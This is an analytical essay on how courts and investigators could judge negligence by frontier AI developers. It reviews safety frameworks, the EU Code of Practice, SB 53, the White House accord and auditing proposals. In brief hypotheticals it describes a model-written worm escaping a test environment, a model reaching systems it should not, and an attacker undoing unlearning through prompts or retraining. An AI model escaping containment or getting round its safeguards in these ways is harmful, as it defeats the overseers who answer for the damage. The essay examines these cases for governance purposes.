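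Programmers don't need a licence or any particular training, so it is hard to say who belongs to the profession. Much faulty software costs its users money without injuring anyone, and courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law. Experts also disagree about development methods. The law professor Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that attempts to define reasonable software development have "proved elusive", and that there is little evidence that any one approach is obviously safer than another.

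The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, gave much the same reason for opposing licences for software engineers, which Texas had introduced in 1998. The ACM announced its opposition in 1999 and the next year left a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to establish software engineering as a profession. It considered licensing premature because there was no agreed body of knowledge that would ensure safe and reliable software if engineers mastered it, so a licence might give the public false confidence. Supporters thought that the public needed some protection in the meantime, and that licensing would push the field to agree on its basics. American engineering boards introduced a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

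The ACM's position is the best argument here for the strong version. If the people who know most about a field say they don't yet know what good practice is, a judge or investigator should hesitate to tell them what it is. But the ACM objected to certifying a whole profession. A field can lack an agreed way to build reliable software and still agree that nobody should store passwords in plain text. Choi notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to list the worst cybersecurity practices, and recommends a similar list for AI. Such a list is probably easier to agree on than a full code, and it would be enough to judge many adoption failures.

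### How scholars apply this to AI developers

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that people in the United States can sue an AI developer without a special statute, because everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following the regulations is usually not enough to clear a firm. They found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so it was unclear what courts would require of them.

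Choi sets out two standards a court could use. Under "reasonable care", the court would ask what a prudent AI developer would have done. Such a developer knows the techniques in common use and can't excuse an omission by saying the whole industry lags behind. But it isn't expected to apply cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. This is less demanding than the EU's test, under which one accessible paper could be enough.

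Under "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, a court would ask only whether the developer had departed from an established practice. Following a respectable minority approach would be a defence. Choi thinks this is arguably the better fit, because AI practices change quickly and vary between uses. It would still expose developers to liability if they did something obviously unacceptable, and it would make experts testify in public about the industry's customs.

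Customary care seems less suitable for frontier AI than for medicine. Medical custom comes from a very large number of doctors, most of whom see their patients in person, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If competition leads all of these companies to skip a precaution, skipping it is the custom. Many of the people a model could harm are also strangers to the company, and custom deserves the least trust in that situation. But *Helling* shows the risk of letting judges with no training in a field decide that a precaution is simple and harmless.

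Choi had some hope that written standards would emerge, because commercial AI systems use similar methods and relatively few people build them. But the early attempts were vague. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, lists broad aims such as safety and fairness, and describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". When Choi's essay appeared, California's legislature had just passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care. The governor vetoed it three days later, and the state has since adopted a narrower law focused on disclosure.

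Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make the bolder claim that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". They reason that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a document such as NIST's framework can matter even if no law requires anyone to follow it. They cite the tugboat case in support but read it loosely. They describe going without a receiver as the common practice, whereas Hand found no custom either way. They also say the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo, but Hand mentioned the small cost without making that comparison.

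The tugboat case shows that a court can require more care than is customary, but it doesn't show that a voluntary document is binding. A voluntary standard can still be evidence of what a careful developer would have done, though the aims in NIST's framework are too vague to be much use as evidence.

Kierans and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that secrecy makes responsibility hard to establish, and that developers should document how they manage risk. A court can't easily find out what a developer knew if the developer wrote nothing down, so firms also have a reason to write less.

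Lawsuits have other limits as a source of standards. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Most cases settle before a judge addresses the standard of care, and the rest can take years. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, in which case the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful. For the next few years, the absence of court rulings against AI developers will therefore be weak evidence that they have been careful.

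### What to show in place of a code

Without a written standard, an investigator who wants to call a harm an adoption failure has to establish four things separately, using evidence from before the harm:

1. **The precaution was available.** Someone in the defendant's position could have obtained it and used it at the time. The best evidence is that a comparable organisation was already doing so, as with the one tug company that supplied receivers. A prototype in a laboratory is usually not enough.
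2. **It was cheap compared with the harm it could prevent.** The cost includes delays, false alarms and side effects as well as money. If nobody knows the probability of harm, the investigator can work out the break-even probability and ask whether anyone could reasonably have believed that the risk was lower.
3. **There was evidence that it worked.** This does not have to be a randomised trial, but it has to be more than the thought that the precaution couldn't hurt. The pressure test in *Helling* falls down here, and so do beta-blockers before surgery, which had official approval as well.
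4. **The people responsible were aware of it, or should have been.** Internal documents, warnings from colleagues and the firm's own earlier practice are the usual evidence. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought radios on board themselves, so they can hardly have been unaware that forecasts were useful.

If any of these is missing, the charge isn't proved, but that doesn't necessarily mean a knowledge gap caused the harm. For example, if people knew about a precaution but could not afford it, they needed cheaper technology or a subsidy more than basic research.

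Van der Merwe and colleagues describe an imaginary case that shows how the test would work for AI. Researchers at a company ask a powerful new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's test environment and damages millions of machines. Suppose the test computers were connected to the internet for convenience. The company could have disconnected them cheaply, which would have closed the worm's route, and the researchers, having asked for a worm, knew it might spread. Leaving the computers connected would be an adoption failure even if no AI standard mentioned it. Suppose instead that the researchers had disconnected the computers, and the worm escaped by a physical route that no security expert had thought possible. The company might still have to pay for the damage, but the harm would result from a knowledge gap.

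## What has been written down for frontier AI

An investigator looking for a written standard for frontier AI in December 2026 will find at least nine documents or sets of documents, ranging from a two-page pledge signed by President Donald Trump to a European code backed by fines. Most require or encourage developers to have a safety process and describe it, but only a few specify what the process must achieve. An outsider can therefore often tell that a developer skipped a step, but rarely whether it did the step well enough.

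It can be hard to tell whether a developer met a requirement. If the wording is loose, two fair-minded readers may disagree. Even if the wording is clear, the company may keep the relevant facts secret, or nobody may have recorded them, as in the Michigan hospitals.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

In September 2023, AI companies began to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. The idea came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also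 committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties.

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed policies from only 12 of the 20 companies. METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

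| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Measures to stop people misusing a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
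| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

Policies from six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all nine elements, while Cohere's had four. That is a fair amount of agreement among competitors. But the counts are a year old, and they show only that a policy addresses a subject.

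The thresholds for biological weapons show how much the content can differ. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. A model meets Anthropic's if it can "significantly help" people with a similar background make and use such weapons. Magic, a smaller developer, would act if its model enabled a non-expert to make a virus or other agent that could cause a pandemic.

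Suppose a trial finds that 10% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure without the model and 15% can with it (invented figures). Under these policies, the company decides whether that increase is "meaningful" or "significant". Under Magic's wording, the result might not count at all, since making a pandemic agent takes much more than completing one procedure.

Some policies also promise very little. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them and still argue that it had kept its word. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely more than most on numerical test scores, which are easier to check. A number can still measure the wrong thing, as Boeing's estimate of battery failures did.

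Microsoft says its framework uses descriptive rather than numerical thresholds because they are more flexible while the understanding of how to assess these risks is "nascent and evolving". This is a reasonable way to run a safety programme in a young field, but with this explanation Microsoft also concedes that the field has no settled practice yet.

All 12 policies allow for revision, so an investigator should find the version that was in force on the day of the failure before using it as evidence against the company that wrote it.

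### International standards for AI in general

ISO and IEC published two relevant standards in 2023, both voluntary. ISO/IEC 23894, from February, is guidance on managing risks from AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from December, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to run its AI work.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing AI risks, carry it out and keep records of the results. An outsider with access to the records can check whether the organisation has done this, and accredited firms already issue certificates on this basis. An organisation cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894, because it contains only advice.

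These are the best documents available by formal criteria. National standards bodies approved them through the ISO/IEC voting procedure, and they have dates, numbered clauses and a working system for checking compliance. But they are meant for any organisation that makes or uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications with it. They set no limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon, and prescribe no particular test for whether a model might break out of its test environment. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a model without testing for either risk, if its own risk process had not required it.

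For most severe risks from frontier AI, the answer to question 1 is therefore yes for general risk management and no for the specific precaution. An investigator could use ISO/IEC 42001 to fault a developer that never assessed its risks, but would find it much harder to fault one that assessed them badly.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 people and organisations. The European Commission and the member states then endorsed it as adequate.

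Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

The safety and security chapter is more exact than anything in the Seoul commitments. Under Measure 4.1, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a company must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Someone with the company's documents could check most of these requirements in an afternoon, but would have to use judgement to decide whether the tiers are "appropriate", as the measure also requires.

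The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are even less open to dispute. A company that signed the chapter must send a first report on an incident involving its model within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

Limited access to documents is a bigger obstacle to checking compliance than wording is. Companies give their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but may publish only summaries or, in some cases, nothing. The regulator can therefore check compliance much better than a journalist or an injured person.

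The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A harm in the autumn of 2026 could therefore involve two models from the same company, only the newer of which must already comply.

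The code is the closest thing frontier AI has to a building code. A signatory that ignored one of its specific measures would find it hard to argue that it had no guidance on what to do.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

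The words "comply with" make a company's framework close to a legal duty rather than a voluntary policy, but the company still decides what goes into it. If two large developers release similar models without outside testing, and only one had promised such testing in its framework, that developer has broken the law and the other may not have. The breach is good evidence that the company knew about the precaution, but little evidence of whether the field had agreed on it. The law also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

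SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't list these practices, and it requires developers only to describe their approach to them. The requirement is also somewhat circular, because much of the evidence for an industry consensus comes from the same companies' frameworks.

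*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design. Rules that come too early may lock in precautions that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and has government bodies verify their claims. In time this should produce the knowledge needed for better rules. The argument is persuasive as policy, but it implies that SB 53 is a way of working towards a standard. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that California still has to decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Until officials settle the level of detail, it will be hard to show that a framework with little detail breaks the law.

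New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. But it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will not yet apply to an incident in December 2026, just as the steamboat rules did not yet apply to a New York steamboat in February 1853.

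### Federal guidance and the order of June 2026

The US government's technical guidance comes from NIST, which published its loosely worded AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI with more than 200 suggested actions, all optional.

The document closest to frontier risks is a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, published its second version in January 2025. The draft recommends, for example, that developers make sure they have managed the risk of misuse before they release a model. A court would have to decide what "managed" means. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in January 2026 it released another draft, on how to run automated tests of language models. This draft is narrower and closer to a method that two laboratories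 could both follow.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks before their release. The review can last up to 30 days and is voluntary for companies (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models. The government has no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

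A developer can't breach an offer, and it isn't entirely clear which models this one covers, because the director of the National Security Agency leads that decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly supported the order but told O'Brien that the basis for choosing models was vague and that the government could use its discretion against companies it was in dispute with.

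The order could still matter under question 5. If a company declined a review and its model then caused a harm that the reviewers would probably have foreseen, the scheme would help show that a precaution was available and would have required only a modest delay of up to a month. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publicly welcomed the order, so none of them could easily claim to have been unaware of it.

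Governments elsewhere have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared institutionally, but weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The organisation is based in Beijing and many contributors work for Chinese companies, but the result is much the same as one would expect from the American documents. Governments have set up AI bodies faster than they have worked out what those bodies should check.

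### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. All six companies had already published safety frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft had also published frameworks but did not sign.

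The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which the signatories call layers:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
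2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the issues they raise.

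Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. The structure is sensible, and an outsider could easily find out whether a company had appointed an auditor or a committee. But a financial auditor compares a company's books with published accounting rules. The accord has no equivalent rules, so each company's auditor will have to use that company's own idea of a robust control.

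The clause on hacking is more definite, but it describes a result. On a literal reading, a company violates it whenever one of its models gets into a system it was not supposed to enter, however careful the company was. A violation would show that something went wrong, but an investigator would still have to name the precaution the company left out.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This last promise may prove the most important, because the accord's most obvious gap is the lack of a shared standard.

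A government task force is supposed to follow up. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has commissioned a report on AI risk and plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

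### Auditors first, standards later

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies and the White House announced some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

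The deadlines come in an odd order, because the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and the board committee may review compliance on the first day there is anything to comply with. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

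A company can reasonably defend hiring an auditor before its standards are final. Agreeing on scope, confidentiality and access takes time, so a company that waited until February to hire an auditor might not get a report until the summer. An experienced auditor could also warn the company that its draft standards are too vague to audit. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own work, and a company that has already chosen its auditor can write its standards around what that auditor can test.

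Another problem is that the minimum standards are "internal." If each company writes its own, there may be six different minimums. Outsiders cannot compare them or tell whether one was broken unless the companies publish them.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that missing a date carries no clear penalty and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The second criticism is a little unfair because the September text names several areas, though it does not say what to look for in any of them. Faisal also reports that contact between the companies and the task force will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This could help the companies agree on a common standard, or it could lead them to settle for whatever the least willing member will accept.

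The most detailed criticism concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One company might agree a narrow scope with a firm that had helped design its controls, receive a favourable report and let customers take it for a general endorsement.

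Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, and would probably gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, which is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy. The criticism itself is easy to verify, because the third commitment doesn't explain the word "independent". Europe's code is somewhat more explicit about what an outside evaluator needs: expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and suitable security.

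### What a frontier AI audit would need

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, set out in detail what a useful audit would involve. They define it as rigorous verification by a third party of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. Their main requirements go well beyond the accord's single clause:

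- **Access.** Auditors need to see inside the model and its training process, read records of decisions and interview staff. At present, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence what an assessor examines, when, and what gets published.
- **Independence.** Auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms prevent a company from shopping around for a lenient firm.
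- **Scope.** An audit covers the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without ever being released.
- **Expiry.** Developers change their systems constantly, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding lapses when they no longer do.
- **Oversight of the auditors.** An accreditation programme certifies them, and a separate body can take the accreditation away, as one does for the firms that audit American companies' accounts.

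Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

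They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The White House has not announced a level for the accord's audits, so a company could presumably satisfy the accord with an audit at the lowest level. Even a level 2 audit would not rule out that the company had hidden something serious.

Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they too have an interest in more audits. But they are frank about what their field can't do yet, which makes their other claims more credible. Others share these doubts. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models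 will create meaningful oversight.

An audit can't replace a standard. The auditors in this proposal would compare a company with its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If all of these require little, an audit mostly confirms that the company does what it says it does. The audit would still help an investigator with question 3, because an outsider's dated report is much better evidence of what a company did than the company's recollection after an accident.

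### How the documents compare

Suppose that in October 2026 a large American developer released a new model worldwide without testing whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer had signed the Seoul commitments and the European code, and had promised such a test in its own framework. An outsider who learned of the omission could easily identify a breach. The developer broke its Seoul promise to assess severe risks, probably broke the European code, and violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. Having made these commitments, it could not plausibly claim that it had never heard of the precaution.

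Suppose the developer did run a test, but used only 12 volunteers, gave them two days and made little effort to draw out the model's full capabilities. The test found no danger, but the model later proved dangerous. The European code sets requirements for the quality of evaluations, so the AI Office might be able to show a breach if it obtained the records. Under SB 53, whether there was a breach would depend on how precisely the company had described its own test. Under the Seoul commitments or the accord, two honest experts could argue indefinitely about whether the developer had complied.

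The table applies the marks of codified consensus practice to each document. All of them are written and dated, so those two marks do not distinguish them. Unlike cardiology guidelines, none grades the evidence behind its advice. "Partly" in the last column means that the document draws on research or on experience in other fields, but does not show that its precautions prevent the severe harms people fear from frontier models. The scores are judgements, and the column on agreement covers only who adopted the document, not how far experts agree with its contents.

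| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Agreed by a competent body? | Specific enough to check? | Supported by evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | None | Partly: companies and two governments | Publishing a framework, yes; the rest, mostly no | No |
| Company frameworks (from September 2023) | Binding on large developers through SB 53 | No: each company adopts its own | Varies; many thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" | Partly |
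| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 (2023) | None, unless a law or contract adopts them | Yes | 42001, yes for processes and records; neither covers specific frontier risks | Partly |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding act | Yes | Largely, for a regulator with access; less so for the public | Partly |
| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Binding | Yes, on disclosure; it leaves precautions to companies | Publishing and reporting, yes; precautions, no | No: it is meant to generate evidence |
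| RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Not yet binding | Yes, on disclosure | Publishing and reporting, yes; precautions, no | No |
| NIST and CAISI guidance (2023–26) | None | Partly: a competent agency, but some of it is in draft | Mostly no; the draft on automated tests comes closest | Partly |
| Order on pre-release review (June 2026) | Imposes no duty on developers | No: a presidential decision | No: there is nothing to breach | No |
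| White House accord (September 2026) | None | Partly: six companies and the president | Appointing auditors and committees, yes; quality of controls, no | No |

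## How far experts agree on what frontier developers should do

Most experts on frontier AI accept the same general precautions, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. They agree much less on how to carry out these precautions and what results are good enough. An investigator has to know both before saying that a developer fell short. Companies and governments can disagree about what makes AI safe even when they have signed the same document.

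### Thirty-nine open problems

The most detailed map of these disagreements comes from Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The 29 authors, mostly from universities and research groups, went through the literature on each stage of risk management and listed questions that they considered unsettled. They gave each question one of three tags:

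- Lack of consensus: scientists and engineers do not agree on the answer.
- Conflict with established risk management: developers' practices do not fit the methods of older industries, or those methods do not suit frontier AI.
- Poor implementation: people seem to agree on what to do, and it fits the older methods, but they do it badly or not at all.

The version from February 2026 has 39 problems, which divide up as follows.

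| Stage of risk management | Lack of consensus | Conflict | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: setting the scope, the goals and the acceptable level of risk | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis: working out how likely and how bad it would be | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation: deciding whether the risk is acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
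| Mitigation: reducing the risk | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| All stages | 8 | 19 | 12 | 39 |

Five of the eight problems that lack a consensus are about analysis, so the scientific disagreement is mostly over how to measure the danger. Ziosi and colleagues posted an updated version in April that lists the same 39 problems and reclassifies none of them.

Reading the bottom row as eight knowledge gaps, 12 adoption failures and 19 cases in between is a reasonable first guess. But the tags apply to open questions about whole processes, while an investigator has to classify a particular harm, and that classification may differ from the process's tag.

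### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Experts have not agreed on how to remove a dangerous ability from a model permanently. Developers can use machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows, for example, knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing techniques suppress such abilities in most situations, but a determined user can bring them back with clever prompts or some further training.

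Suppose a developer used the best unlearning method available and an attacker reversed it. The method failed because nobody knew how to make the removal last, which is a knowledge gap. The resulting harm may still be an adoption failure if the developer had another way to prevent it. An attacker can retrain a model most easily with a copy of its weights, and a developer can't take the weights back after publishing them. A developer that published the weights knowing that unlearning was reversible could have kept them private instead, without first solving the unlearning problem. The drawback is that outside researchers and smaller firms benefit from open models.

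Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may become another alternative. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Filtering also costs money and removes some harmless text by mistake. If it proves reliable, the kind of harm that reflects a knowledge gap today could count as an adoption failure in a few years.

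### Precautions that developers carry out badly

The governance of internal deployment is among the problems tagged as poor implementation. Developers often use their most advanced models in-house before releasing them, for instance to write code. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may largely lack procedures for deciding when and how to use models this way. The same research proposes borrowing oversight rules from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and from reactor research. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to write down who may use a new model, for what, and who has to approve it. If staff gave an unreleased model access to important systems without a risk assessment, and the model then caused damage, the missing assessment would look like an adoption failure.

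Incident reporting has the same tag. Aviation and cybersecurity have long-standing systems for reporting failures, while public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, and only a small fraction of the incidents in them lead to any visible response. There is also no shared definition of a reportable AI incident. A company that concealed a clear-cut break-in by its model would have little excuse, but one that failed to report harm that built up over months of conversations could argue that nobody had told it such harm was reportable.

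Safety margins may be the clearest example. Europe's Code of Practice requires companies to include a margin when they decide how much risk to accept, in case their tests missed some of a model's abilities or their safeguards stop working. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often don't include one. Choosing the size of a margin takes judgement, but a company that signed the code and left no margin departed from a written standard.

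### Why the largest group fits neither label

The tag for conflict with established risk management can apply when developers ignore a method that would work, which is close to an adoption failure, or when the method does not work on frontier AI, which is closer to a knowledge gap. It is often hard to tell which is the case, because nobody has tried the method on frontier AI for long enough.

Engineers use hazard and operability studies, for example, to look for dangers in an industrial process. A team takes each quantity in the process, such as the flow through a pipe, and asks what would happen if there were none of it, or more or less than intended. This works well for a system with known parts and limits, but a general-purpose model has no comparable set of quantities to check, and its effects depend on what millions of users and other programs do with it. Researchers have proposed versions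 for AI but have little experience with them so far.

Suppose a model causes harm through an interaction that its developer never listed. If the developer didn't search for hazards in an organised way, it skipped a known precaution, though an investigator would still need evidence that a search would have found this hazard. If the developer searched carefully and missed the hazard, the search method was inadequate. Both cases get the same tag, so an investigator has to look at what the developer did.

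### Capability thresholds and numerical risk limits

The most important conflict is over how much risk is acceptable. Some older industries set numerical limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These limits apply to the harm itself, as does the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for airliners.

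Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, meaning levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. But the risk depends only partly on what a model can do. It also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, what other obstacles they would face and how much damage they would do.

For example, suppose tests show that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. (All these figures are invented.) If there is one attempt every ten years, the model adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. If there is one every hundred years, the model adds two. Both cases fall on the same side of a capability threshold because the test result is the same. A limit of ten expected deaths a year would rule out the model in the first case and allow it in the second.

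Nuclear operators work to numerical limits on deaths, but AI developers have a fair reason for preferring to set limits by capability. They can test what a model can do, but nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt such an attack, so a limit on deaths would force them to guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, as Boeing's battery estimate did.

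This excuse may not last equally long for every risk. Researchers have begun to estimate the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks in steps:

1. They choose a realistic attack and break it into stages.
2. They estimate how often attackers succeed at each stage without AI.
3. They use test scores and other evidence to estimate how much AI would help.
4. They combine the stages into an overall estimate of the harm.

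They have built nine such models. Cyberattacks are common, so there is more experience with them than with engineered pandemics, which have no precedent. Safety failures will probably change from knowledge gaps to adoption failures at different times for different risks, as they did for the various causes of boiler explosions.

Regulators set the limit for airliners, whereas AI companies set their own. Some companies treat a crossed threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others respond with specific safeguards. Two models with the same test results could therefore be treated differently, even if both companies followed their own rules.

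Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be the company's previous model, a competitor's model, or the world before such models existed. European transport regulators make a similar comparison but require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A looser rule that allows small increases can let risk build up unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases.

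### What the count of open problems can't settle

Ziosi and colleagues assigned the tags themselves, and another group might have assigned some differently. For example, they tag the confusion over baselines as poor implementation, even though developers have no shared baseline to implement. They give model documentation the same tag, but write that researchers still need to work out what information is necessary and sufficient. Both problems look at least partly like knowledge gaps, so developers could not yet fix all 12 of the problems tagged as poor implementation just by adopting existing precautions.

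The review of mitigations also leaves out security, such as protecting a company's network from intruders, and this omission probably shifts the count in the opposite direction. Security is an older field than AI safety and has written standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, so including it would probably have added to the implementation group.

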